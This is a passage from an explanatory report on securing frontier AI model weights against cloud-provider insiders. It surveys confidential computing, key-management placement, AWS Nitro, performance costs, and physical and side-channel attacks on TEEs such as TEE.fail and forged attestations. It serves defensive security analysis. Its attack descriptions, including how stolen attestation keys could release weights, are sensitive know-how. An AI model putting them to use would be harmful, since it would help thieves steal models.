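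The State Department's security team noticed unusual access to the department's mail systems on 15 June. The next day it received alerts from a rule it had written to flag suspicious mailbox access. The rule depended on a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence, which the department happened to have. Microsoft at first assumed that someone had stolen a user's password or taken over a device. It didn't discover until 26 June that the tokens used to access the mail hadn't come from its identity system.

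Microsoft then investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft of the key, including that an insider took it when it was created. In September 2023 it published a post giving a probable cause. It admitted to the Cyber Safety Review Board that November that this account was inaccurate, and corrected the post in March 2024 after repeated questions from the Board. When the Board finished its review that month, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had got the key. The Board concluded that the intrusion "should never have happened", that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate, and that other cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked.

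This case is probably the most worrying of the five for a lab. The hackers took email, and nobody has shown that their key could give access to rented servers or a key management service (KMS). But a KMS also relies on identities, so a thief who could forge an approved identity could get a lab's weights decrypted without bribing anyone.

The hackers also had enough time. They were in some mailboxes for at least six weeks. A thief who moved data at only 100 kilobytes per second for that long would remove

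$$42 \text{ days} \times 86{,}400 \text{ seconds} \times 10^{5} \text{ bytes per second} \approx 3.6 \times 10^{11} \text{ bytes} = 360 \text{ gigabytes}$$

That is nearly three times the 125 gigabytes that a compressed, partial copy might take up.

Criminals have also reached an AI company's development machines through the cloud provider hosting those machines, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026).

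### Taps on the links between data centres

The remaining case involved copying data in transit, which needed no access to a server. In October 2013 the Washington Post reported that the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were copying traffic on the private links between Google's data centres, and between Yahoo's. The report drew on documents that Edward Snowden had taken from the NSA. Google encrypted the connection between a user and its systems, but data then travelled between its buildings unencrypted. The agencies relied on an unnamed telecoms operator outside the United States for secret access. According to one document, there were more than 181 million new records in 30 days.

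Google said it hadn't given any government such access, and it sped up the work it had already begun to encrypt the links. The attackers belong in RAND's top category, and a supplier that most of Google's users had probably never heard of gave them access.

A lab that serves a model from several sites has to send the weights between them, often over fibre that its provider leases from a telecoms operator. An egress limit can't stop a thief from copying the weights in transit, because the lab itself is sending them. The thief can't use the copy if the lab encrypts the weights before they leave the server and keeps the key to itself. If the provider encrypts the link instead, the telecoms operator can't read the weights, but the provider still can. In both cases the protection ends when a server at the other site decrypts the weights to run the model.

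## How does confidential computing try to keep the provider out?

Confidential computing tries to hide the weights and users' data from the provider by processing them inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a processor. The processor stops everything else on the machine, including the operating system and hypervisor that the provider controls, from reading the TEE's memory. It also turns off the debugging tools that would let an administrator watch a program run. The provider's staff can still start the TEE, cut its power or disconnect it from the network, but if the design works, they can't see inside it.

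The design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic published in June 2025 assumes an attacker who fully controls every machine and network around the TEE, including the storage that holds the encrypted weights. A cloud provider's most powerful insiders have roughly that much control. The design covers only models in service. A lab that trains a model outside a TEE has unencrypted weights until training ends, and has to protect or destroy those copies by other means.

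### From an encrypted file to a running model

1. **The lab encrypts the weights before uploading them.** It encrypts the weights with a data key, and encrypts the data key with a second key that stays in the key management service (KMS). The provider can then store the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key like any other files.
2. **The provider starts the TEE.** Inside it runs a loader, a program that fetches a model, decrypts it and runs it. The loader contains no secrets, because anyone could find them by taking the program apart. It can reach the outside world only through one narrow connection to the host.
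3. **The hardware signs an attestation.** The loader creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it. The hardware takes a fingerprint of the software in the TEE and signs a statement containing the fingerprint and the public key.
4. **The KMS checks the statement and releases the data key.** It confirms that the signature came from genuine hardware and that the fingerprint is on its list of approved software. It then decrypts the data key, encrypts it again with the loader's public key, and sends it back.
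5. **The loader decrypts the weights.** It uses its private key to recover the data key, decrypts the weights inside the TEE, and starts answering requests.

With $h$ for the software's fingerprint, $pk$ for the temporary public key and $k$ for the data key, the exchange in steps 3 and 4 is

$$\text{TEE} \rightarrow \text{KMS}: \ \text{Sign}_{\text{hardware}}(h, pk) \qquad\qquad \text{KMS} \rightarrow \text{TEE}: \ \text{Encrypt}_{pk}(k)$$

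All of these messages pass through the provider's host, so an engineer there could record them. The recording would be useless without the private key, which never leaves the TEE. If the engineer replaced the public key, the signature would no longer match. If the engineer altered the loader to reveal its private key, the fingerprint would change and the KMS would refuse the request.

The lab has to keep the list of approved fingerprints short and current. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if the lab leaves an old version of the loader on the list after someone finds a flaw in it, an attacker can start that version, get the key released to it, and exploit the flaw. The KMS must also reject a TEE running in debug mode, because debug mode lets an outsider inspect the TEE. NVIDIA says its own version of this design doesn't address other dangers, including vulnerable code inside the TEE, an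 application that logs users' prompts, a corrupt administrator of the key-release system, and physical attack.

### Extending the protection to accelerators

A processor's TEE isn't enough, because the accelerators do most of the computation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two ways to include them.

An accelerator may have its own confidential computing features. In the purest design, the KMS releases the key directly to the accelerator, and the processor only passes along encrypted data that it can't read. NVIDIA's current chips instead need a TEE on the processor as well. That TEE decrypts the weights, encrypts them again for the accelerator, and puts them in shared memory, and the accelerator then copies and decrypts them. Thiergart and colleagues consider this a gap. They say that memory isolation and code checking on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend on the processor's TEE, so a flaw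 in an Intel or AMD processor could expose weights even if the accelerator itself is sound. They point to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that doesn't require trusting the processor.

If the accelerator has no such features, the lab can attach it to the processor's TEE. In one version, the processor or hypervisor lets only the TEE communicate with the accelerator. In the other, the whole virtual machine is the TEE and includes the accelerator. Data travels unencrypted between the processor and the accelerator, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic say this approach "is not airtight". If the hypervisor enforces the restriction, the lab also has to trust whoever wrote the hypervisor.

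Published accounts disagree about whether model weights stay encrypted in the memory of NVIDIA's chips. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) says they do. *The Serialized Bridge* (Yin and Wang, 2026) says the chip blocks access to the memory but doesn't encrypt it. Yin and Wang are probably right, since they rely on a detailed reconstruction of the design and Jain and colleagues reached the same conclusion. Encrypting the memory would add little protection against an administrator who attacks through software, but it would matter against someone who can probe the memory itself.

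Large models are harder to protect because they must be split across several accelerators, and the links between those accelerators need protection too. A B200, one of the Blackwell chips, has 183 gigabytes of usable memory, so a one-terabyte model needs at least six of them, and a lab would normally use all eight in a server. These accelerators constantly exchange intermediate results over NVLink. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave such links out of their design. According to Yin and Wang, NVIDIA handled the problem on the older Hopper generation by giving one tenant the whole group of accelerators and treating the links between them as private. Blackwell encrypts the traffic and lets several tenants share the switches that connect the accelerators. Yin and Wang ran two confidential tenants at once on a server with eight B300s, and each could see only its own two accelerators.

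The program that configures those switches still runs on the provider's side. A tenant can check its own virtual machine and accelerators, but gets no attestation of which version of that program is running or where the switches are sending its data. This seems a smaller problem than a badly placed key, because the traffic is encrypted and data sent to the wrong place should be unreadable. A lab can reduce the problem by renting whole servers.

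When a model is too large for one server, its data also has to cross the network between servers. Asad and Grunseid describe this as structurally harder under confidential computing. Neither they nor Yin and Wang measured a multi-server setup, although it may be normal for the largest models.

### Who holds the keys

The TEE protects the weights from the provider only if the provider can't get the key some other way. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the KMS.

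| Place | Who can change the release rules | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's own service | The provider, and anyone who takes over the lab's cloud account | The provider is technically able to decrypt the weights |
| Machine the lab controls | The lab | The lab must build and defend a KMS itself |
| Inside the TEE | Nobody, without changing the software's fingerprint | Keys are hard to keep through a restart |

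The provider's own key management service (KMS) is the most convenient option, and some providers' services can already check attestations. But the rule that only an approved trusted execution environment (TEE) may have the key is a setting in software that the provider runs. Employees with enough access to the service could change or bypass that setting and, without attacking the TEE, use the KMS to decrypt the weights, which the provider already stores.

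An outsider who took over the lab's administrator account could do the same. In an example from Pattern Labs and Anthropic about Amazon's cloud, the attacker finds the encrypted weights in storage and the key that protects them, then makes one small edit that gives the stolen account permission to use the key.

If the lab runs the KMS on its own machine, the provider has the encrypted weights but neither the key nor the rules for releasing it. This requires some difficult engineering. The lab has to protect the keys as well as a specialist would, and its software has to check attestations correctly, since a mistake could let a fake TEE pass. Key requests also cross an outside network, so a broken connection could stop new servers from loading the model. The lab could rent the machine from a second cloud provider, whose staff might then be able to reach the key but would still need the encrypted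 weights from the first.

Putting the KMS inside the TEE gives the strongest protection, because the key is created there and never leaves. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's SL4 and SL5 as effectively requiring this. But some TEEs have no permanent storage, so a key kept only in memory disappears when the TEE stops. The designers can keep that TEE running all the time, but a power failure could still make the encrypted weights unreadable. A backup of the key would solve this problem, but thieves could steal the backup.

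Whichever place the lab chooses, Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key. For especially risky models, they suggest keeping the KMS offline until a server needs the weights. That would work better for a model that only a few people are allowed to use than for a popular service that starts new servers all day.

### Why everyone has to check the code

An attestation shows which code is running but not whether it is safe. A loader that decrypted the weights and sent them to the host would still have a valid fingerprint, so the lab has to read the source code before it approves a fingerprint. The provider and the users have reason to check the code too, because a loader could also save prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the code open to at least the lab and the provider, and preferably to everyone.

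Reading the source code isn't enough, because the fingerprint identifies the finished program built from that code, and whoever built it could have added something. The lab couldn't rule out a hidden function that leaks weights if the provider built the program, while the provider and users couldn't rule out one that records their data if the lab did.

A *reproducible build* closes this gap. The same source code always produces the same program, bit for bit, so each party can build its own copy and compare it with the published one. Every step has to be reproducible, from compiling the code to packaging it for the TEE. Where that isn't possible, the parties can use analysis tools to compare the finished program with its source, or accept a program that an independent group has built and others have checked.

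Matching copies of a program can all be corrupted if everyone built them with the same corrupted compiler. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a 2016 conference talk that found TEE build tools being downloaded over an unencrypted connection, where an attacker could have replaced them. They also advise putting as little outside software in the TEE as possible, since a flaw in a standard library there could expose the weights.

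NVIDIA is less demanding, saying that in practice the parties don't need unrestricted access to each other's source code and can instead agree on signed files, approved fingerprints, network routes and logging rules. It leaves source review and reproducible builds to "high-assurance deployments", which would surely include a frontier model. Labs may resist source review because their serving software contains optimisations that they would rather not show to a provider that also develops AI. Outsiders need to inspect the code to check the promise to users, but if the aim is only to protect the weights, the lab alone has to be satisfied with it.

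### AWS Nitro

AWS tries to keep its staff out mainly by designing servers without a way for them to log in. In its Nitro System, which runs its modern servers, separate cards handle storage and networking, a security chip protects the firmware, and a small hypervisor has no login. Staff maintain a server through a limited set of commands, each of which AWS authorises and logs. AWS says there is "no mechanism for any system or person" to log in to these hosts or read a customer's memory, and that even its most privileged operators can't bypass this. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, adds that the restrictions are part of AWS's service terms, which gives customers a contractual claim.

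AWS hired NCC Group, a British security firm, to review the design. Liguori's *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* lists the seven claims that NCC Group examined. Three are that the maintenance commands can't reach customers' content, always require authorisation, and always leave a log entry. The other four are that employees can't log in to a host, read stored content on encrypted volumes, read encrypted network traffic, or put their own code directly onto a host. NCC Group found no gaps in the design that would undermine any of these claims.

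The review was much narrower than this result might suggest. *Bewertung der Sicherheitsaussagen bezüglich der AWS Nitro System APIs* (Redford and Kuan, 2023), the German edition of NCC Group's report, describes a review based on interviews with AWS's engineers and design documents that AWS supplied. The reviewers did no hands-on testing and didn't check in detail how AWS had built the components. They excluded the hypervisor, the firmware, the Nitro cards and their software, the wider control plane, and physical security. They wrote that they couldn't guarantee that AWS's information was correct or that the real system matched the design.

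The report is therefore decent evidence that AWS's design gives maintenance staff no route to customers' data, but not that the hypervisor is free of flaws or hidden functions. Part of its reasoning is that AWS has no business reason to give employees such access. This is true of the company, but a bribed employee would have a financial reason to seek access. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that a third party "verified" the restriction on operators, but that word is too strong for a review of this kind.

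AWS has since launched the Nitro Isolation Engine, in 2026. According to Wilson, AWS produced 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof that the engine prevents virtual machines from accessing each other's information. This is much stronger evidence than an interview for the code it covers, but it can't show that a particular server is running that code. Customers still depend on AWS's own checks for that.

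With TDX, Intel's version of encrypted memory, the hypervisor never has the keys to a virtual machine's memory, so a provider could install a malicious hypervisor and still see only encrypted data. Nitro's protection, by contrast, depends on the hypervisor working as AWS describes.

| | AWS Nitro's operator restriction | Encrypted memory, such as Intel TDX |
|---|---|---|
| What stops an administrator | No login or command returns a customer's memory | The memory is unreadable without the processor's key |
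| What a malicious hypervisor could do | Possibly read the memory | Stop the virtual machine, but not read it |
| Whose hardware and software the lab must trust | AWS's | The chip maker's |

Nitro and encrypted memory can also be used together. The difference between them matters most when the threat is an insider with a lot of control. Nitro protects well against a maintenance engineer acting alone, but much less against the people who write, approve and sign the hypervisor, or an executive who could direct all of them. With encrypted memory, those people would need a flaw in the chip, help from its maker, or the key to read the data.

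AWS describes Nitro's confidential computing as "always on", but the industry definition that Pattern Labs and Anthropic use requires an attested TEE, and Nitro customers have to set up attestation separately. A lab that does so can also guard against theft by its own staff. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* describes machine images that deny access even to the customer's administrators.

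### How much speed the protection costs

Estimates of the slowdown from confidential computing range from almost nothing to 40 percent, mostly because researchers tested different workloads. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) tested a single accelerator that switched repeatedly between three small models. Confidential computing slows model loading in particular, so this was close to a worst case. A lab that keeps one large model in memory for days would see a much smaller slowdown.

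| Tests by | Hardware | Work | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One NVIDIA H100 | Switching between models of 7 to 8 billion parameters | 31–41% |
| Yin and Wang | One B300 with Intel TDX | Serving models of about 26 to 35 billion parameters, default settings | 13–27% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 with Intel TDX | Serving a model of 8 billion parameters, standard software | 34–39% |
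| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s with Intel TDX | Serving a model of 229 billion parameters, tuned software, fairly long replies | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s with Intel TDX | Training models of about 41 and 43 billion parameters | 10–13% |

The accelerator's own calculations barely slow down. Yin and Wang found that a B300 multiplied matrices at 99.8 percent of its normal speed. The delay comes from moving instructions and data between the processor and the accelerator. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, each instruction took about 12 microseconds longer to send, and generating the next piece of text took about 185 instructions:

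$$185 \times 12 \text{ microseconds} \approx 2.2 \text{ milliseconds}$$

Each step lasted 4.5 milliseconds without confidential computing and 6.8 with it, so this delay accounts for nearly all of the difference. Software can bundle many instructions so that the delay occurs far less often. Larger models also spend longer on each step, so a fixed delay slows them by a smaller percentage. That fits the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), which reports a loss of under 7 percent for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and almost none for one with 70 billion.

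Yin and Wang instead attribute the slowdown to small copies of data into the accelerator, which took 44 times as long as usual and accounted for nearly all the lost time in their tests. Slower instructions didn't explain the gap. They used different software and models, so both explanations may be correct. Their remedy is similar to the earlier one, with data moving between the processor and accelerator less often and in larger batches. Changing one setting recovered 57 percent of the lost speed. They also cut the time to load a model of 120 billion parameters from 287 seconds to 8.4, which makes it practical to start servers when demand rises.

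Tuning can't remove the overhead of encrypting traffic between accelerators. Asad and Grunseid measured that encryption reduced the links' capacity by 10 to 18 percent. This explains why training, which exchanges data constantly, slows more than serving. Serving on eight accelerators slowed by about 14 percent when replies were short.

Even a small percentage is expensive at a frontier lab's scale. On a site with 100,000 accelerators, a 3 percent loss wastes the work of 3,000. At $2.65 an hour, the H100 rental price from May 2026, that comes to

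$$3{,}000 \times \$2.65 \times 8{,}760 \text{ hours} \approx \$70 \text{ million a year}$$

Renting the whole site would cost about $2.3 billion. A 13 percent loss in training would cost about $300 million, so a lab has more reason to hesitate about using confidential computing for training.

Both Blackwell studies come from Confidential.ai and Phala, companies that sell confidential AI services and benefit from low figures. They also published the poor results with standard software, which makes the good ones more believable. But Yin and Wang's main results come from single runs, and neither company tested a model with a trillion parameters.

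### Who uses it in late 2026

Suitable hardware is widely available. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell accelerators support confidential computing, and *AI Security Priorities* also lists AMD's MI300 and Amazon's Trainium among the platforms engineers can already work with. The paper calls the gap between demonstrations and production systems "substantial". Labs still have to manage keys at scale, and they have to monitor the service and investigate incidents without being able to look inside it.

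Among model developers, the Canadian company Cohere has gone furthest in selling confidential computing. *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that the company added confidential computing to its existing Model Vault service in September 2026. Cohere says that neither it nor the cloud provider can see customers' data, and it plans to publish the serving software so that auditors can check this claim.

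OpenAI is at an earlier stage. On 25 November 2026 it announced that it was testing Private Inference with a small group of customers (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference*). *AI Security Priorities* reports that Microsoft and OpenAI, and Amazon and Anthropic, are working to bring confidential computing to their production services. That work and Anthropic's published designs are evidence that Anthropic is developing confidential computing, but not that it is using it. Apple's extension of Private Cloud Compute to NVIDIA accelerators at Google is another large deployment, but Apple was still phasing in its protections in the summer.

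OpenAI and Cohere present their services as protection for customers' data. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat protecting the data and protecting the weights as independent goals that need separate designs. A lab could keep its customers' prompts inside a TEE but store its weights with the provider, encrypted with a key in the provider's KMS. These services therefore don't show that any lab has made its weights inaccessible to its provider.

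Smaller companies such as Phala, NEAR AI and Venice use TEEs as a selling point, according to *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026). The security researcher HD Moore recently planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, which passes users' requests to many providers, then disconnected three of them. Miller says that one was apparently Phala, which runs only TEE-based services. A prompt can also leak before it reaches the TEE or through the approved code inside it, so this doesn't show that anyone broke a TEE.

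Shared standards are at an early stage too. *AI Security Priorities* notes that different makers' TEEs have no common format for attestations. A lab that rents several kinds of hardware must therefore write and maintain a separate check for each, and a mistake in any of them could release the key to the wrong machine. In September 2026 the company OPAQUE proposed an open standard for tying weights to approved hardware. Its public demonstration used made-up attestations instead of real chips, according to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026).

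## Does that protection hold when the attacker can touch the hardware?

The companies that make confidential computing hardware don't promise that it will protect data from an attacker who can touch it. NVIDIA's threat model covers data-centre and support staff who work "through normal platform control". It excludes physical attacks and side channels, which are indirect signs of what a program is doing, such as how long a memory access takes. AMD also excludes physical attacks. Intel (2025) says its server memory encryption gives "limited confidentiality protection, and no integrity or anti-replay protection" against attackers with physical access, and that it published this limit in 2021.

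These exclusions matter little to a customer who mainly fears hackers or other tenants, but far more to a lab that fears its provider, whose staff are in the building every day. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) point out that chip makers designed server TEEs for data centres where the operator provides physical security, while many customers use them so that they don't have to trust the operator.

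### What server chips gave up

A processor keeps most of a TEE's data in memory modules, the removable boards that plug into slots beside it, and encrypts whatever it sends there. Intel's earlier TEEs for personal computers mixed a number into the encryption that changed with every write. With $m$ for the data, $a$ for its address in memory, $n$ for the changing number and $k$ for the processor's secret key, the two designs produce

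$$\text{PC chips: } E_k(m, a, n) \qquad\qquad \text{server chips: } E_k(m, a)$$

Without $n$, the same data at the same address always looks the same when encrypted. Someone who taps the connection can't decrypt the data but can see when a value recurs. Server chips also lack the PC chips' protection against replay, in which an attacker replaces current data with an old copy.

Keeping a separate number for every small block of memory takes space, and the processor has to fetch and check the number at each access. According to Chuang and colleagues, the simpler design was meant to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte. The trade made sense for AI, since a processor with the old limit would have to handle a one-terabyte model in about 2,000 pieces.

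### Three attacks through the memory slot

In autumn 2025, university researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small board that sits between a memory module and its slot.

Researchers at KU Leuven and in Britain developed Battering RAM, which uses an interposer that KU Leuven says costs less than 50 euros. The device behaves normally while the server starts, so it passes the checks that Intel and AMD introduced after the team's 2024 BadRAM attack. The attacker can then switch it to redirect protected addresses to locations they control, the researchers told The Hacker News (2025). On Intel's SGX, a TEE that protects a single program, this let the team read and write protected memory at will. The attack also works on SEV-SNP, AMD's protection for whole virtual machines.

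WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only observes memory traffic. The team built a dictionary that matched encrypted values to the data behind them, and used it to recover the key that signs a machine's attestations. Both WireTap and Battering RAM work on DDR4, an older type of memory.

Most of the WireTap team then extended the method to DDR5, the memory used in current servers, and called the result TEE.fail. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but Chuang and colleagues built theirs for under $1,000 with second-hand parts, tweezers and a soldering iron. They took an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. They also recovered signing keys from inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. AMD had added a feature that hides encrypted memory from the hypervisor, but it doesn't hide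 that memory from someone who taps the wires.

| Attack | Protection broken | Memory | Equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel SGX | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | Attestation key |
| Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 | Under €50 | On SGX, free access to protected memory |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Attestation key on Intel; other secret keys on Intel and AMD |

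Estimates of how long these attacks take vary, but even the longest would fit into a scheduled repair. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) gives three minutes for TEE.fail. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 review by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, gives about 15 minutes for TEE.fail and under 45 for WireTap.

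However, TEE.fail requires control of the host's operating system as well as physical access. At a large provider, the attack would therefore normally take a technician and a host engineer working together. They would also normally have to switch the server off to fit an interposer, then wait for the lab to reload its model.

The chip makers have mostly declined to act. Intel decided not to issue a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, for WireTap or Battering RAM. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the later attack of that name affects its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors, but leaves the company's position unchanged. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigations. Both companies had already said that their protections don't cover such physical attacks, so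 they can fairly say they broke no promise. A lab that relied on the phrase "confidential computing" without reading the threat model would still have overestimated its protection.

### Why a stolen attestation key is worse than leaked memory

Operating systems allocate memory in pages, usually of about 4 kilobytes each. A one-terabyte model fills roughly 244 million pages, so a thief who read one would have almost nothing. Dictionary attacks work on data with few possible values, such as the results of some steps in using a secret key. Weights are a poor target for them because the processor encrypts 16 bytes at a time, enough for eight two-byte weights, and the same combination of eight rarely recurs.

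The rest of the protection depends on the attestation key, a short secret used to sign statements about what a machine is running. The key management service (KMS) releases the lab's data key to any machine that presents a valid signed statement. A thief who has stolen an attestation key can sign a false statement that the lab's approved loader is running in a genuine TEE, and send it from an ordinary computer with no protection. If the KMS accepts the statement, the thief can decrypt the whole model, and the log would show an approved request.

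The thief could also take the attestation key from any genuine processor of a suitable type, not just the one in the lab's server. They could buy one second-hand and attack it at home, without guards or time pressure. They would then need only a copy of the encrypted weights and a network route to the KMS. A dishonest storage or network administrator at the provider might be able to supply both, without anyone having to open a server in the data centre.

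Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the main step by using their stolen Intel key to sign reports for machines that had no TEE protection. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, which let them run AI software outside any TEE while appearing to pass NVIDIA's checks. They targeted blockchain projects and tools for running AI models, not a frontier lab's KMS. A lab can block the version of the attack that uses a second-hand processor by accepting attestations only from processors it has listed, but this doesn't help if the thieves take the key from a listed processor.

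Protecting attestation keys alone wouldn't be enough. In another test, the team took a secret key directly from the TEE of a blockchain called Secret and used it to obtain the master key that the whole network shares. A lab's data key is also in processor memory while the loader uses it, so it could presumably leak the same way.

### Attacks by software alone

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) suggests that some attacks don't require physical access. It describes how software can extract the root secret behind attestation on AMD's EPYC Milan, a server processor from 2021. AMD derives a new signing key from that secret for each firmware version, so someone who has the secret can produce the key for a repaired version while running a vulnerable one. A lab would be wise to take Milan processors off its KMS's list.

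*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates an attack that exposes users' prompts on current Intel hardware. Before a language model processes a prompt, a program called a tokeniser converts it into numbers by looking up pieces of words in a table. The table is in encrypted memory, but a hypervisor can observe which parts of that memory the virtual machine uses. Each piece of text leaves a recognisable pattern of lookups, so whoever controls the host can reconstruct the prompt.

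Prompts reconstructed from a single recording were on average 91.5 percent similar to the originals for Meta's Llama 3.2 and 94.2 percent similar for Google's Gemma 3. The attack worked on three generations of Xeon processors. The tokeniser runs on the processor, so encrypting the accelerator doesn't help. However, the test machines each had only one virtual processor and 8 gigabytes of memory. Prompts would probably be harder to reconstruct on a server that handles many at once.

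Intel and AMD leave the defence to their customers. Intel's reply, *TDXRay* (2026), says that software inside the TEE can prevent the leak if its developers follow Intel's guidance. AMD's reply, also titled *TDXRay* (2026), classes the techniques as known behaviour outside its threat model. Hornetz and colleagues built a software defence, a tokeniser whose memory accesses look the same whatever the text, and found the slowdown acceptable with Llama 3.2's full vocabulary of 128,000 entries. *OTRO* (2026) develops the same idea. Hornetz and colleagues say they warned Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others in November 2025, so those labs have had a year to replace any ordinary tokeniser they still run in a TEE.

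Side channels can expose weights too, but so far only on a tiny scale. *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025) used software that controlled the host to recover all the first-layer weights of a network with 11 inputs from an SGX enclave, but recovered deeper layers only partly. Getting each weight to within 1 percent took about 20 queries, so a trillion-parameter model would take about 20 trillion, even if the method worked on every layer. The method also targets calculations on the CPU, while frontier models run mostly on accelerators.

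### What this means for accelerators

None of the three interposers connected to an accelerator. A data-centre accelerator's fast memory is in the same package as its computing chip, so there is no slot for an interposer. Reaching the connections between them would take specialist equipment and could easily destroy a very expensive part. But an attacker who succeeded could probably read the weights directly, because this memory is apparently unencrypted. Jain and colleagues explain that encrypting it would slow every access.

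The links between components are easier to reach than the memory. Jain and colleagues cite an earlier attack, Hermes, that reconstructed an exact copy of a neural network by recording traffic between a processor and an accelerator. Confidential computing encrypts that link. But Chutes, a company that built a confidential computing service on older Hopper accelerators, says traffic between the eight accelerators in a server is unencrypted. NVIDIA treats a tap on the board that carries this traffic as outside its threat model. The traffic is mostly intermediate results, so a tap would threaten users' prompts more than the model's weights.

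Access control on accelerator memory can also fail. *GPUBreach* (2026) used Rowhammer, which disturbs memory cells by repeatedly accessing their neighbours. This let one program read everything in a card's memory and recover another program's encryption keys. The target was a desktop or workstation card without confidential computing, and the attacker had to run a program on the same card, which a lab that rents whole servers doesn't let strangers do.

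A thief who wants the weights would therefore do better to attack the processor beside an NVIDIA accelerator, because the processor's TEE decrypts the weights first. Researchers have forged attestations for software that was supposed to run on protected accelerators. Such a forgery could plausibly release a frontier model's weights, though this is a small inference from that result.

### Which defences would help?

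**Fresher memory encryption** would fix the cause by making the same data look different each time it is encrypted. This requires new processors because, according to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has said it can't change the encryption hardware with an update. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for such a fix. Intel offers a mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors that checks for memory tampering, and recommends it against attacks like Battering RAM. The mode can't detect an interposer that only reads memory traffic, because such an interposer doesn't change anything.

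**Tamper detection** has a mixed record. Battering RAM evaded startup checks by activating only after they had finished. Sensors on racks and cases, such as Google's, should do better against interposers, except during a scheduled repair. Hornetz and colleagues suggest a monitor inside the virtual machine that looks for the unusual memory activity their attack causes. It would help against a hostile hypervisor but wouldn't detect a passive tap on the memory.

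**Proof of a machine's location** is meant to stop a thief from passing off a computer at home as one in a guarded data centre. In Sakurai's design, the organisation that manages a server signs a certificate containing the processor's unique identifier. Whoever checks an attestation also checks that its identifier matches a certificate. In tests, this added about 5 milliseconds to each check. An alternative using a separate security chip took 300 to 550 milliseconds, according to figures Sakurai cites. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD has one intended for cloud providers.

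These certificates show who manages a machine, and whoever checks them has to trust that organisation to be honest. Sakurai's threat model excludes attackers who can physically reach the organisation's own machines, such as a provider's technicians. If the provider signs the certificates, a lab learns only that the server is managed by the company it was worried about. The scheme is more useful if the lab signs them itself after its own staff have inspected the servers. It would then also stop an insider from using a processor at home.

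*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* reports that in the first half of 2026, Microsoft's Azure supplied proof that a confidential virtual machine was running in its cloud. Google's standard confidential virtual machines did not, though work on this was reportedly under way.

**Scattering the weights in memory** is meant to make a stolen copy hard to use. Serving software normally stores a model's layers in long, orderly blocks, so a thief who copies the memory can tell which parts belong together. CloakLM, by Jain and colleagues, shuffles the layers and spreads them across small pages in random order. It also floods the link to the accelerator with meaningless traffic to slow copying.

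Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on NVIDIA L40S accelerators, which have 46 gigabytes of memory each. Without CloakLM, they reconstructed models of up to 11 gigabytes from copied memory in about eight hours, but with it they couldn't reconstruct even 64 megabytes in that time. CloakLM didn't slow the models' answers, but the extra traffic added about 1.1 seconds of loading time per gigabyte. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take about 18 minutes longer to load, or less if several accelerators loaded in parallel.

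The same traffic raised the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from about 45 seconds to just over eight minutes. At the slower speed, a full terabyte would still take only

$$\frac{1{,}000 \text{ gigabytes}}{48 \text{ gigabytes}} \times 8 \text{ minutes} \approx 167 \text{ minutes}$$

or under three hours, which is no great obstacle when a model stays in memory for days. The shuffling is the more important defence, but the test of it was generous. The simulated thief tried different orders of the pieces until the model gave a known answer. A better method might match pieces by their statistical patterns, and a real thief could spend months on the puzzle instead of eight hours. Each piece is still unencrypted.

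CloakLM also assumes that the lab can trust the hypervisor and operating system, because anyone who controls them can look up where each page went. On an ordinary rented virtual machine, it therefore can't protect against the provider's host engineers. Inside a TEE, the host shouldn't be able to look this up, so the two defences could work together. Jain and colleagues describe them as complementary but didn't test the combination.

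### Which provider insiders does confidential computing stop?

Whether the protection holds depends on where the lab keeps its keys. The table applies to a lab that runs its own key management service (KMS), encrypts its stored files, and has no exploitable flaw in its own software.

| Provider insider | Theft of weights | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Storage or network administrator | Stopped, if the KMS accepts only listed processors | Could otherwise use an attestation key stolen from a machine elsewhere |
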